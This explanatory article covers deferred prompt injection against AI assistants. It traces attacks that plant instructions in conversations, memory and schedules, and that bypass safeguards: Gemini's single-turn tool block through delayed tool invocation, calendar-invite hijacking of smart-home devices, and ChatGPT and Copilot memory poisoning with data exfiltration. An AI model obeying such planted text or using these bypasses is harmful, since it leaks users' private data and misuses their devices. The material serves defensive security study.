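# Prompt injection that plants deferred actions in the memory and schedules of AI agents

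## What does it mean for an injected instruction to act later?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The attacker puts an instruction in text that the model will process, and the model follows it. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the victim's assistant, so they place the instruction in an email, a shared document or a web page. When the victim asks the assistant to read it, the assistant carries out the attacker's instruction along with the victim's request. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea, and most test suites since then have tested for harm in the same session in which the model reads the text. But an injected instruction can also lie idle during that reading and take effect later. It may act after the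 user's next message, in a different conversation three weeks later, or when a timer starts the assistant at night while nobody is at the keyboard.

### Contexts, sessions and what survives them

A language model takes in text and writes a continuation. It can draw only on what it learned in training and on the text it is given, which is called its context. The context includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages, the model's own earlier replies and any documents the software has fetched. The model can only write text, so to search a mailbox or send a message, it writes a request in an agreed format (a tool call). The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the context. An agent is a model that runs in this loop, often for many steps, with tools that can change things outside the conversation.

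A turn is one user message and everything the assistant does in response. A session is one continuous conversation or run, and when it ends the software discards the working context. A bare model would start the next session from nothing, so developers have given assistants places to store information. Long-term memory is stored text about the user or past work that goes back into the context in later sessions. *After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose long-term memory is an ordinary file. The agent can edit this file with its file-writing tool, and at the start of every session the software silently adds the contents to the front of the system prompt. Coding agents reread project files in much the same way. *Bad Memory* (2026) gives CLAUDE.md in Claude Code and AGENTS.md in Codex as examples.

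Some agents also have a scheduler. Xu and colleagues describe a heartbeat, a timer that wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default with a fixed prompt to read a task file and carry out the tasks listed there. The agent can also write to that file.

### Why a model follows the wrong text

When a user asks a model to summarise a page, the model receives the request and the page as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model obeys. Engineers can fix a similar weakness in databases by sending commands and data separately, so that the database engine never runs the data. A language model has no such separation built in, because it processes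 both only by predicting the next token, and David C thinks the problem may never be fully fixed.

Developers wrap each part of the context in tags for its role (user, the model's own reasoning, tool output) and train models to treat tool output only as information. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether these tags determine how a model internally represents the role of a text. They trained simple classifiers to identify the role from the model's internal activations, using identical passages of web text in different role tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. In an ordinary conversation about gardening, the classifiers gave passages written in the style of the model's reasoning an average probability of 85 percent of being reasoning. The average was 83 percent with the tags removed and 85 percent with the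 whole conversation wrapped in user tags. Style therefore outweighed the developer's tags, and an attacker can control the style of injected text.

The same measure also predicted whether attacks would succeed. Over 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where measured confusion was lowest to 70 percent where it was highest. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues attached forged reasoning to an injected command, then had a second model rephrase the reasoning to change its style while keeping its argument. Average success in getting models to answer harmful requests fell from 61 to 10 percent. The models they name (gpt-oss, o4-mini and the GPT-5 family) date from 2025, so these percentages are a poor guide to today's products. The mechanism is more worrying, because it doesn't depend on particular wording that a developer could train a model to resist.

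None of this would matter much if the program could not act. Security engineers call a program that can be tricked into misusing its authority a confused deputy. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates source code, on a commercial time-sharing system. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in that same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission there, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records. The compiler had authority from two sources, its own permissions and the user's, and had no way to keep them apart.

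A confused deputy is a program with authority that ends up using it for someone who lacks it. An AI assistant fits this description closely because it has its owner's access to mail, files and accounts, and it also reads text from strangers. Hardy's remedy was to tie each permission to the one file it was for. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit what the deputy can do.

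### Planting, waiting, trigger, execution

A deferred attack has four stages, illustrated here with an invented, harmless example. Nadia has an assistant with long-term memory and permission to place grocery orders.

- Monday 2 March, planting. Nadia asks the assistant to summarise a gardening newsletter. White text on the white background tells any assistant reading it to remember that the user serves rhubarb to guests. The assistant writes a correct summary and saves the note.
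- 2 March to 16 April, waiting. The session closes and its context disappears. Nadia deletes the newsletter. She uses the assistant most days, for train times and letters, and nothing odd happens.
- Thursday 16 April, 18:10, trigger. In a new session Nadia asks for a menu and a grocery order for six guests. The request matches the note, which comes back into the context.
- Thursday 16 April, 18:11, execution. The assistant makes the tool call that places the order, with two kilos of rhubarb in it.

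Put a bank account number in place of the rhubarb and the timeline stays the same.

To plant an instruction, an attacker needs the model to read the text and something to store it. The attacker usually cannot write to the memory file directly. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes in its definition that the agent stores the text through its normal operation, and that the stored version may be a summary that shares few words with the original. The stored text may be an order to do something when a condition holds or, as with Nadia, a false fact that spoils an action she did request. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate strategies.

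They also give a test for delay. Let *U* be 1 if an interaction achieves the attacker's goal and 0 if it does not. The attack is deferred if *U* = 0 for the interaction *t* that plants it and *U* = 1 for some later interaction *t* + *k*. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) use a stricter test, which requires the assistant's first turn to complete the user's request with the same tool calls it would have made on clean data. Nadia's case fails this test because saving the note is an extra tool call. The attack they study stays in the conversation, so the assistant doesn't need to save anything.

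Stored text has no influence until it re-enters an agent's context. Xie and colleagues therefore use a slightly different set of four stages (injection, persistence, incorporation, activation), in which incorporation is the text's return to context. Agents load some stores by default in every session but draw on others only when a search finds something relevant to the request, so an attacker's note in one of those may never be read.

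The trigger can take many forms. Szczepaniak and colleagues built theirs from key phrases such as "thanks", from activities such as summarising email, and from characteristics of the text, but a date would also work. The last stage, execution, is an ordinary tool call made with the owner's authority, and one planted instruction can be executed many times. Xu and colleagues express the chance of success as the probability of planting multiplied by the probability of triggering given that planting has succeeded, and they score the two separately. A low overall success rate can mean that agents rarely store the attacker's text, or that they store it often but seldom act on it, and the two call for different defenses.

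All four stages appeared in a toy system as early as 2023. Greshake and colleagues gave a GPT-4 chat program a simple memory and exposed it to an injection that made it store part of the attack. After a reset, the program behaved normally. When the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory, the injection took effect again, and the program went back to talking like a pirate.

In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) describe injection as the first of seven stages of a kind of malware they call "promptware". The stages are initial access, privilege escalation (getting past the model's refusals), reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, lateral movement to other systems or people, and action on the objective. Planted memories belong to the persistence stage. In an essay of the same title on Schneier on Security, the same four people argue that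 defenders should assume the first stage will succeed and try to stop the attack at a later stage.

### Where an instruction waits, and how far away it fires

Researchers have given these attacks many names in 2026, including explosive prompts, sleeper attacks, carryover attacks and stored prompt injection, and they differ on how much later the instruction must act. Szczepaniak and colleagues accept a later turn of the same conversation, while Xie and colleagues require a later session. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) enforces the separation between sessions strictly. It injects the instruction in one session, runs two harmless sessions and triggers the instruction in a fourth, with each session isolated from the others' conversation history. Without that isolation, the agent could read the instruction in the old conversation, and the experiment would no longer test memory.

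In May 2026 Maloyan and Namiot, in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, proposed a classification that covers most of these cases. It sorts them by where the instruction waits, with five possible places, and by what separates its planting from its firing, with four kinds of separation. The instruction can fire in a later session. It can fire through another channel, as when text from a group chat affects the owner's email. It can reach another person, such as one of the owner's contacts. It can also fire in another execution environment, where a program other than the agent performs the final step.

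| Where the instruction waits | What brings it back | Example | Separation from the planting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation | The model processes its context again | Ordinary injection within one session | None |
| Long-term memory | A later request on the same topic | An email becomes a memory note, which later causes an outgoing email | Later session or other channel |
| A skill (a saved procedure) that the agent wrote | The agent loads the skill | A skill from a group chat also loads in the owner's private sessions | Other channel |
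| A file | Another program reads it | A line in a start-up file runs when the owner opens a terminal | Other execution environment |
| A scheduled job | A timer | A recurring job sends its reports to the attacker's address | Other execution environment |

The last three examples and the outgoing email in the second row are scenarios, not actual incidents. Maloyan and Namiot worked them out largely from the source code of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs continuously on its owner's computer. Their paper includes no worked example of harm to another person.

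Their table puts each attack in one cell, but the four kinds of separation are independent, and one attack can involve several. An attack can also wait in more than one place. In the scheduled-job scenario, described in a later section, the attacker's address is stored first in a memory note and then in the job. A more serious gap is that the scheme has no category for a later turn in the same conversation. An instruction that waits for the user's next "thanks" stays in the same conversation and channel, so it shares a cell with an instruction that acts at once, although the two can meet quite different defenses.

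Maloyan and Namiot also classify attacks by what triggers them: a request from the owner, the agent's own autonomous loop, or something outside the agent, such as a timer. They distinguish these attacks from backdoors trained into a model. The attacker supplies text and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

### What an attacker gains from delay

A filter on incoming text checks the newsletter on 2 March, when the assistant does nothing alarming with it. If the text passes, the filter does not check it again. Restrictions on tools can also end before the instruction acts. Google's Gemini withheld a sensitive tool only during the turn in which it read untrusted content, and Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini* showed that an instruction in an email could make Gemini call that tool one turn later.

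The request on 16 April really does come from Nadia. Li and colleagues point out that the later request can be unrelated to the one that brought in the attacker's text, so the user has no reason to be on guard. They add that a monitor will find nothing hostile if it checks only what the agent reads while serving the later request. The attacker's text comes from the agent's own storage, which the software may present as background about the user or even as part of the system prompt. An approval screen that shows only which tool the agent wants to use won't reveal the problem either, because a grocery order is normal. To show where the rhubarb came from, the software would need a record of provenance, which a later section covers.

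Tracing the harm afterwards is hard for similar reasons. Nadia has deleted the newsletter, the attacker has not been in touch since, and the assistant may have written the note in its own words.

Delay also lets the attacker choose when the instruction acts. Szczepaniak and colleagues list four possibilities. The instruction can act only for a particular person or organisation, only during valuable work such as code review, on a set date or after an event, or when the user is signing off and has stopped paying attention. Their experiments directly test only the last. The other three follow from the same mechanism, but the researchers leave measuring them to later work.

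Delay also has disadvantages for the attacker. The attack works only if the model first saves the text and later obeys it. The attacker must also guess weeks ahead what the user will ask, and can't adjust the wording if the guess is wrong. If Nadia had not invited anyone to dinner, for example, the note would have had no effect.

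## Why did blocking tools for a single turn fail?

An attacker can usually count on the user sending another message, because people nearly always type something after reading a summary, if only "thanks". The planted instruction is still in the conversation when they do. Waiting for that message was enough to bypass a safeguard Google had built into its assistant. More than two years after Google first heard about the trick, the researcher who reported it was still demonstrating new versions.

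### What Google blocked

In November 2023 Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, tested which of Google Bard's tools an injected instruction could start. Google, which has since renamed Bard to Gemini, called these tools Extensions. Some looked up flights, hotels or YouTube videos, while the Workspace Extension could open the user's email and documents. In one test Bard called four Extensions in a single response, including those for flights and hotels, but it did not call the Workspace Extension.

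He inferred from the outside, by watching which tools ran, that Google had added a rule to stop the assistant from calling the tool that reaches private data after untrusted content enters the context in the same turn. He also said that other vendors had not yet adopted anything like it.

Google probably singled out that tool because it can expose private text. A hotel search triggered by a stranger's email would puzzle the user, but a mailbox search would also bring private text into a conversation that the stranger is already influencing. The stranger would then need only a way to get the text out. Bard once provided one, because an injected instruction could make it display an image from a web address with private text appended, and the request for the image carried that text to the attacker's server. Google had fixed this flaw by the time Rehberger published his findings in 2024.

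Another advantage of the rule was that it didn't rely on the model to tell instructions from data, which current models do imperfectly, as *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) acknowledges. A block in the surrounding software works even when the model has been completely fooled, as long as the block is active when the model makes the tool call.

### The bypass

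Rehberger got around the block by requesting no tool calls during the turn when it applied. The attack, which he named delayed tool invocation, has four steps.

1. The attacker sends the victim an email. The hidden text describes a task for later and a condition for starting it, which can be a keyword or simply the user's next request.
2. The victim asks Gemini to summarise the email. Gemini reads it, and the attacker's text enters the context. The block is in force, but there is nothing for it to stop.
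3. The victim reads the reply. They might notice something strange in it, or they might not.
4. The victim asks their next question. The condition is now met, and Gemini calls the Workspace Extension.

In his demonstration, the planted task was to find a document about cats in the user's Drive and print it. Gemini did so on the second turn, although the user had not asked for the document.

| | First turn | Second turn |
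|---|---|---|
| User's message | Asks about the email | Asks something else |
| Untrusted text that arrives in this turn | The email | None |
| Untrusted text in the context | The email | The same email |
| Can injected text start a Workspace search? | No | Yes |

The attack harmlessly showed people their own notes about cats, and Rehberger rated its impact at the time as limited because Google had closed the image route for extracting data. He warned that the impact would become high if someone found another route, or if Google added Extensions that could write or change things. He had reported the bypass in November 2023, and Google confirmed it was tracking the issue. According to Techzine, Google restricted Gemini's ability to display links, then did nothing further about delayed tool invocation itself, with no known way left to extract data.

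That decision was defensible for an assistant that could only look things up. But it was safe only as long as Gemini gained no new way to send data out and no tool that could take actions, and Google was adding both.

### Why the call passes for the user's wish

By the second turn, the model's context holds the first request, the email, the model's reply and a new message from the user. The new message is genuine, but the email has already told the model that when the user writes again, they want a certain tool to run. Nothing in the context reliably marks that interpretation as the attacker's. In Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, Rehberger explains the result as a mistake about intent, in which Gemini runs the tool as if the user had explicitly asked for it.

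He used a refined version there, which he likens to phishing. Hidden text in a document gets Gemini to write the condition into its own summary and end with a friendly question, such as whether the user would like to learn more. A user who answers "yes" is agreeing only to hear more about the document's subject, but under the planted condition that answer starts a tool. In that demonstration, it was the tool that saves long-term memories, which the next section covers.

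The summary also puts the attacker's condition in the assistant's own reply, which the software labels with the assistant's role tag. A defense that distrusts only tool output and uploaded files would therefore miss it. Ye and colleagues found that even a correct tag is a weak guide for the model, and here the tag identifies the wrong author.

The block outside the model fails for a simpler reason. In the second turn, the user has sent a new message, the assistant has read no new email, and the requested tool is one the user is entitled to use. Many innocent conversations fit this description. For example, someone might ask for a summary of a message from their landlord and then ask the assistant to find the lease in their Drive, which a block lasting beyond the first turn would hinder. So the rule in effect treated any new message from the user as a sign that the user was back in charge.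 Because it checked only for a new message, it allowed a document search after a "thanks", which doesn't authorise one.

### An invitation in the calendar

By early 2025 Gemini could switch household devices on and off, delete appointments and open apps on an Android phone. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) tested what an attacker could make Gemini do with these abilities by sending the victim an email, a shared document or, in most cases, a meeting invitation.

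The assistant the researchers attacked was a group of agents under one coordinating model, which they call the orchestrator. They name Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1.5 Pro, both long since superseded, as examples of this model. The orchestrator divides the user's request into tasks and gives each one to a specialised agent, such as the one for Google Calendar or the one for Google Home. Google allowed only the orchestrator to start an agent, so the calendar agent could not call the home agent directly. Google also had each agent work in a private context and pass only its output back to the orchestrator.

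These restrictions rely on malicious content staying within the calendar agent. But that agent's job is to report what is in the calendar, and the attackers had put their instruction in a meeting title. When the user asked about the week's events, the agent correctly returned the list, including that title. This put the attackers' instruction in the context of the coordinator, the only component allowed to start every other agent. The isolation worked as designed, but it only controlled which component could start an agent and did not check whether an attacker's text had led to that decision.

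The instruction then told the coordinator to wait for a polite word such as "thanks" or "great". When the user thanked Gemini for reading out the events, the coordinator started the home agent, which carried out the attacker's command. In separate runs, Nassi and colleagues opened the windows of an apartment and turned on its boiler and lights. They used their own accounts and recorded the results on video.

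Google had already restricted what Gemini could do with some dangerous devices. In November 2024, *Control your smart home devices with the Gemini mobile app on Android* (Willison, 2024) quoted Google's notice that the Google Home extension could not perform some actions on gates, cameras, locks, doors and garage doors, though it could control lights, heating and window coverings. A list of restrictions limits the damage from any command, whoever gives it, so it protects more reliably than a guess about intent. But somebody has to think of every device, and Google's examples of restricted devices did not include windows.

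The attack on private data needed two invitations. The title of one made Gemini add a web address containing the names of the day's events to its answer whenever the user asked about the calendar. The title of the other made Gemini open that address when the user said "thanks". The phone's browser then sent a request to a site that logs its visitors, and the titles of six meetings appeared in the log. A variant sent by email leaked the subject line of a message. Google had stopped Gemini from leaking data through images and links in the chat window, but an assistant that can open a browser can also leak data through the addresses it opens.

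The attacker needed little more than the victim's email address. Depending on the user's settings, Google Calendar may add invitations before the user accepts them, either from anyone or only from known senders. Nassi and colleagues point out that some likely attackers, such as a boss, a former friend or a jealous spouse, would count as known.

### Fourteen scenarios and the 73 percent

The study lists 14 scenarios and rates the risk of each by combining an impact score with a likelihood score. It adapts this method from ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for assessing cyber threats to cars.

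| Risk to the user | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Critical | Streaming video of the user through Zoom, opening windows, taking emails, a self-spreading worm |
| Very high | Taking details of meetings, phishing |
| High | Abusive messages, switching on the boiler, switching lights, finding the user's location |
| Medium | Spam, deleting or adding calendar events, downloading a file to the phone |
| Low | Disinformation |

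Nassi and colleagues carried out 11 of the 14 attacks themselves. For disinformation, one of the other three, they refer to Rehberger's memory attack. They present phishing as an easy extension of their spam test, in which Gemini recommended a Kickstarter project and supplied the link. They infer from the email leak that a worm could collect a victim's contacts and email the same injection to them.

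Each scenario's impact is its highest grade on four scales (money, daily operations, safety and privacy), which run from negligible to critical. Opening the windows has a critical impact. It is graded severe for safety, since a burglar could climb in, but critical for privacy, since somebody could photograph the resident.

Likelihood is the average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. Nassi and colleagues describe nearly all the attacks in the same way:

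- equipment: an ordinary laptop (3)
- expertise: a graduate's knowledge of computers (2)
- opportunity: any time (3)
- knowledge: the victim's email address (2)
- preparation: less than a day (3)
- user interaction: a common request, such as asking about upcoming meetings (2)

The average is 15/6, or 2.5, which falls in the "very likely" band because that band begins at 2.4. Phishing scores lower because the victim has to type in their details, which reduces the last factor to 0. A matrix then converts the likelihood and impact grades into a risk level. For instance, a very likely attack is a high risk if its impact is moderate and a critical risk if its impact is critical.

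Nassi and colleagues report that 73 percent of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but their own list rates ten of the 14 scenarios high or above, which is 71 percent. The 73 percent probably comes from counting the Zoom attack twice, which would give 11 out of 15. Their table shows that attack once by calendar and once by email, and an abstract for a talk on the same work, in Thinkst's *Invitation Is All You Need!*, puts the number of exploits at 15.

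The scoring method matters much more than the discrepancy. None of the six likelihood factors measures how often Gemini obeyed the injected text. "Very likely" means that an attack is easy to attempt and takes few resources, so an attack that worked one time in fifty would get the same score as one that never failed. Even if every likelihood dropped by one level, though, the same ten scenarios would still be rated high or above. The share of high ratings depends more on the impact grades. The scale counts even a negligible effect on the user's physical surroundings as moderate, so a stranger turning on the lights becomes a high risk. Regrading the lights and the boiler as minor would lower the share to eight of 14, or 57 percent. The demonstrations are better evidence than the percentage because they establish that the attack route existed in a product people were using.

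Nassi and colleagues sent their findings to Google on 22 February 2025, some 15 months after Rehberger's report. Google asked for 90 days and then described several fixes, including more requests for the user's confirmation. Nassi, Cohen and Yair reproduce Google's longer statement on the study's website. In it, Google says it checked the fixes by rerunning the original prompts with many variations. It also calls the scenarios "theoretical", although there is a video of them. But by March 2026, the abstract of a conference talk on protecting Gemini and Workspace, in Thinkst's *Securing Workspace GenAI at Google Speed* (2026), counted the hijacking of an agent through a calendar invitation among "real-world attacks".

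### The bypasses of March 2026

Rehberger spoke at the same conference, on 4 March 2026. According to the abstract, in Thinkst's *Your Agent Works for Me Now* (2026), his talk covers "delayed tool invocation and intent activation tricks that bypass existing mitigations". The details below come from another writer's summary of the transcript, *Your Agent Works for Me Now* (2026), and from a companion page, *Delayed Tool Invocation*. The summary presents delayed tool invocation as a new finding, but Rehberger had published it two years earlier. The newer part is what he calls intent activation.

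By this account, Google's block depended on what the user asked for, not just on the turn. Gemini made the Workspace tool available when the user's request appeared to call for it. If the user mentioned email or the calendar, an attacker's injected text could then trigger the tool even within the same turn. If the user mentioned neither, the attacker could gain access by delaying the action until the next turn. This suggests that the block relied on signs of what the user wanted, which an attacker may be able to forge.

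Rehberger put a delayed instruction in a document whose title read like a request to make an announcement in the living room. Gemini then had a Google Home speaker announce "Johan is here. Trust no AI." The summary describes this as a bypass of the fixes Google had made after the calendar study. Rehberger thinks it worked because the document's title enters the context along with its text, and Gemini's intent check treats the title as something the user wants. He inferred this from the assistant's behaviour, without seeing Google's code, and *Delayed Tool Invocation* lists it as an open question. If he is right, an attacker can pass the intent check by also writing a title that resembles a user's request.

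He also described how he persuaded Google's security team that the original Workspace bypass was real. He sent them an email containing the instruction. They asked Gemini about it, and the Workspace tool ran on the next turn.

The ChatGPT demonstration had a milder result. After ChatGPT summarised a document and the user typed "yes", it changed the user's personalisation setting to "quirky". Rehberger noted that ChatGPT did not seem to have a block like Google's, so the delay was bypassing the model's own caution rather than a hard rule. OpenAI classified the report as a guardrail problem rather than a security vulnerability and passed it to the team responsible for guardrails. That response is reasonable when the only effect is a changed personalisation setting, but it would be less so if the same method could trigger a tool that sends money or email.

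It is less clear why a delay would help when there is no block to outlast. Rehberger suspects that repetition helps. If the assistant copies the planted condition into its reply, the condition appears twice in the context, and he cites work by Google researchers showing that models without a reasoning step do better when a prompt is repeated. The "yes" may matter more, because it gives the model what looks like permission. He reports no controlled test of either idea.

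### One turn of protection for text that stays

The original flaw fits in two lines of notation. Let *r*(*t*) be 1 if the assistant reads untrusted content in turn *t*, and 0 if it does not. The rule that Rehberger inferred in 2023 blocks the sensitive tool when

*r*(*t*) = 1.

But the model writes its response from the whole context, so an attacker's text can influence it whenever

max(*r*(1), *r*(2), …, *r*(*t*)) = 1.

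Both conditions are 1 in the turn when the email arrives. In the next turn, the first usually returns to 0, while the second stays at 1 until the session ends or the software drops the old text from the context. Every attack in this section that crosses from one turn to the next relies on the protection ending with the turn while the attacker's words remain in the context. Google's isolation of its agents had a similar weakness, because its protection stopped at a boundary between components but the attacker's words passed beyond it.

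The block still had some value. Kaspersky's *Attacks on Gemini* lists Google's check on what the agent does right after reading an email among the company's more effective safeguards. When someone at the talk asked Rehberger whether the idea was fundamentally flawed, he called it a step in the right direction. The block did stop the simplest attack, in which the agent reads the email and searches the mailbox in a single turn. To get around it, an attacker had to add a condition and rely on the victim to keep talking to the chatbot, which people usually do.

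In 2025, Rehberger recommended that once untrusted data has entered a chat, every call to a sensitive tool should need the user's confirmation. This makes the second condition a rule, and it would also require confirmation for the legitimate request for the lease. Later sections discuss the drawbacks of such rules and whether people read the confirmations.

MITRE, an American non-profit, now includes the technique in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The entry, *Delay Execution of LLM Instructions* (AML.T0094), covers instructions that wait for a keyword or the next interaction, and it lists controls that last for a single turn among the things they bypass. The accompanying case study of Rehberger's work, reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Planting Instructions for Delayed Automatic AI Agent Tool Invocation*, carries the label "exercise" because the victim was a researcher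 who had sent himself the email.

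## How can a document or web page plant a false memory?

An instruction that waits for the user's next "thanks" disappears when the conversation closes. If the assistant saves it to long-term memory first, it can return in the next conversation and many after it. An attacker normally cannot write to that memory directly, so the document or web page has to make the assistant's software do it.

### Two ways into memory

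One way an AI agent saves a memory is by calling a tool during the conversation. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* describes how this worked when OpenAI introduced memory in 2024. If a user asked ChatGPT to remember that they liked cookies, the model called a tool named "bio" and a "Memory updated" notice appeared with the reply. The model generates the text that the tool saves, so a stranger's document that the model has already processed may influence what goes into memory.

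In the second way, the software waits until the conversation is over, or until a set time, and has a model condense it into notes, so no tool call is needed in the conversation. ChatGPT has moved towards this method. Since April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a background process has drawn up memories from users' past chats, and in June 2026 OpenAI began releasing a memory system that relies much more on this process. Anthropic has moved away from it. According to its help page *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude used to summarise a user's chats every 24 hours and now saves separate topics during the chat.

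A tool call is a distinct event, so a developer can block it, log it or announce it to the user. When software writes the summary, the attacker only needs the summarizing model, which the user never talks to, to treat the text as worth keeping. The material for such summaries is also growing. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail among the sources that memory can draw on, depending on the user's plan and region. Strangers write much of what is in a mailbox, but the ChatGPT attacks described below are older than this design, so they don't show whether an email could plant a memory through it.

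Condensing a conversation also tends to remove the record of who said what. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, using 350 pairs of conversations. In one conversation of each pair, the user states a claim, such as that they live in Seattle, while in the other, the same claim comes from an outside report or the assistant and the user never confirms it. The researchers tested seven models with each of seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most adapted from widely used memory systems. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the model stored some unconfirmed claims as if the user had endorsed them. The remaining combination avoided this error only because it stored no unconfirmed claims.

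On average, the models kept 26 percent of the unconfirmed claims, and about two thirds of the notes they kept had lost the limits that came with the source. Most of these claims were ordinary remarks, not attacks. An attacker who gets a sentence into the summary can therefore often expect the summariser to omit that it came from a web page.

### How a saved note returns

When Rehberger got ChatGPT to reveal its system prompt in 2024, he found the user's memories listed at the end. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested attacks on reconstructions of later products. Its version of ChatGPT receives retrieved memories in a separate system message, and its version of Gemini receives them at the end of the system prompt. In both, a memory planted by a stranger's document appears alongside the developer's instructions.

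Some software gives the model the same notes every time. *MemoryDojo* (2026) traced an injected email instruction through Letta, a memory system for agents. The instruction entered memory in the first session, and Letta saved it in a block that is always visible. As a result, just before the twentieth session, it was at the top of the list of memories Letta was about to give the model.

Software that instead searches its store for notes relevant to the request can also retrieve irrelevant ones. *MemoryDojo* recorded a search in another system, Memora, that returned 12 facts. The software then added seven past episodes linked to those facts. The search had not returned the poisoned episode, which was added because it was linked to a harmless fact. A planted memory may therefore be retrieved even if the attacker guesses wrongly what the user will ask later.

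### ChatGPT: false facts, then a leak

In May 2024, soon after the memory feature appeared, Rehberger tried to plant memories in ChatGPT from a Google document, an image and a web page. When he referred to the document in a chat, ChatGPT read it, saved each item in its list as a separate memory, and used those memories in a new conversation. According to a news report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data* (2024), the false memories described a user who was 102 years old, lived in the Matrix and insisted that the Earth was flat. Planting memories from the image also worked, and Rehberger could create dozens of memories at once or delete all the genuine ones.

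At first, ChatGPT read the web page but did not call the memory tool, and Rehberger suspected a hard rule against calling tools after browsing. But when the page contained instructions to create a picture as well as a memory, ChatGPT sometimes did both, and an instruction to act in a later turn also worked a few times. A hard rule would have stopped every attempt, so he concluded that the protection depended on a language model's judgement. He counted only two or three successes with the picture and called the delayed version flaky, so the web page would have been an unreliable method for a real attacker that month.

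OpenAI closed Rehberger's report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability. His next demonstration sent the user's words to someone else, which makes that view harder to defend than if a false memory affected only what a chatbot tells its own user.

Rehberger's Embrace The Red post *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes a web page that made ChatGPT save an instruction rather than a false fact. In every later conversation, ChatGPT leaked the user's message and its own answer through the address of an invisible image, the same kind of leak that Google had fixed in Bard. The chat looked normal to the user. Rehberger adds that such a memory could also let an attacker send ChatGPT new instructions.

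The attack needed two separate flaws, one that let untrusted text write to memory and another that let ChatGPT send text out by loading an image. An attacker who could only write to memory could mislead the user but would learn nothing about them, and a leak through images alone would stop when the conversation ended.

Rehberger reported the image flaw in April 2023, and OpenAI addressed it that December with a check on whether an address was safe to display. The check ran in the user's app, and only the web version had it. This left the iPhone app exposed, along with the macOS and Android apps OpenAI released in 2024. Rehberger reported the complete attack in June 2024. OpenAI closed the image route in the macOS app in September, and Rehberger presented the work publicly on 20 September.

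OpenAI's repair stopped the data theft Rehberger had demonstrated, although he noted that its address check could still let small amounts of text through. It did not fix the memory flaw, and Rehberger wrote at the time that a website or document could still make ChatGPT store arbitrary memories. An instruction already in memory would also remain there, able to use any new way of sending data out that OpenAI introduced by mistake. Google had taken a similar risk when it blocked the known ways of leaking data from Gemini but did not fix delayed tool invocation.

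### Gemini: an answer of "no" also worked

Google also gave Gemini a memory, at first only for paying subscribers. By late 2024, Google appeared to have extended its block on sensitive tools to the tool that saves memories. Rehberger got around the block with delayed tool invocation.

In February 2025, Rehberger published an otherwise harmless text about Albert Einstein with a hidden instruction at the beginning. In this phishing-like demonstration, Gemini's summary included the attacker's condition and ended with an offer to tell the user more. Embrace The Red shows that the condition covered "no" as well as "yes" and "sure", so a user who declined the offer would also have triggered it. Rehberger typed "yes", and Gemini saved a false nickname, an age of 102, a taste for ice cream and cookies, and a belief in a flat Earth. When he asked Gemini how old he was, it answered from the planted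 memory.

The attacker's text was in the conversation for a single turn before Gemini saved it to memory, where it could stay indefinitely. Anyone who read far enough into the summary could see the condition, and Gemini displayed a notice when it saved the memory, with a link to the list of saved memories. Google judged both the likelihood and the impact of the attack to be low. Rehberger worried that people would find such conditions harder to notice as models gave longer answers.

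### Microsoft Copilot: both halves fixed

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an office assistant that can read a user's email, chats and documents. Microsoft added a memory to it in 2025 and turned it on by default. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a 2026 write-up of a conference talk, describes how Rehberger repeated both of his ChatGPT results in Copilot. One document made Copilot store a memory that the user was 102 and preferred answers in Mandarin, and from then on it answered English questions in Mandarin. Another document made it delete memories, which an attacker could use to hide evidence of an attack.

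For the leak, Rehberger used another text about Einstein, and again either "yes" or "no" was enough to make Copilot save a memory. The memory said that the user wanted passwords and codes displayed in a small web page inside the chat. The page used a font from Rehberger's server. When the user later pasted a password into a new conversation, Copilot built the page, and the browser requested the font from an address that contained the password. Microsoft had stopped these pages from loading ordinary images, but they could still load fonts.

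Microsoft told Rehberger that it had fixed the planting and deleting of memories in December 2025, and it closed the typeface route on 5 March 2026. He thinks the memory fix probably consists of further training and filtering of incoming text. If so, planted memories are less likely but still possible, whereas a browser block on outside typefaces works every time.

In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) published an account of memory attacks and credited Rehberger as the first to find them, alongside Håkon Måløy and Gal Zror. In its example, a shared document contains hidden instructions that do nothing when the assistant reads them. Days later, in an unrelated conversation, they cause the assistant to save the attacker's text to memory. The example doesn't explain how the document's text carried over from the first conversation to the second, which it must have done for the instructions to be triggered.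 In Rehberger's demonstrations, the assistant saved the memory one reply after reading the document.

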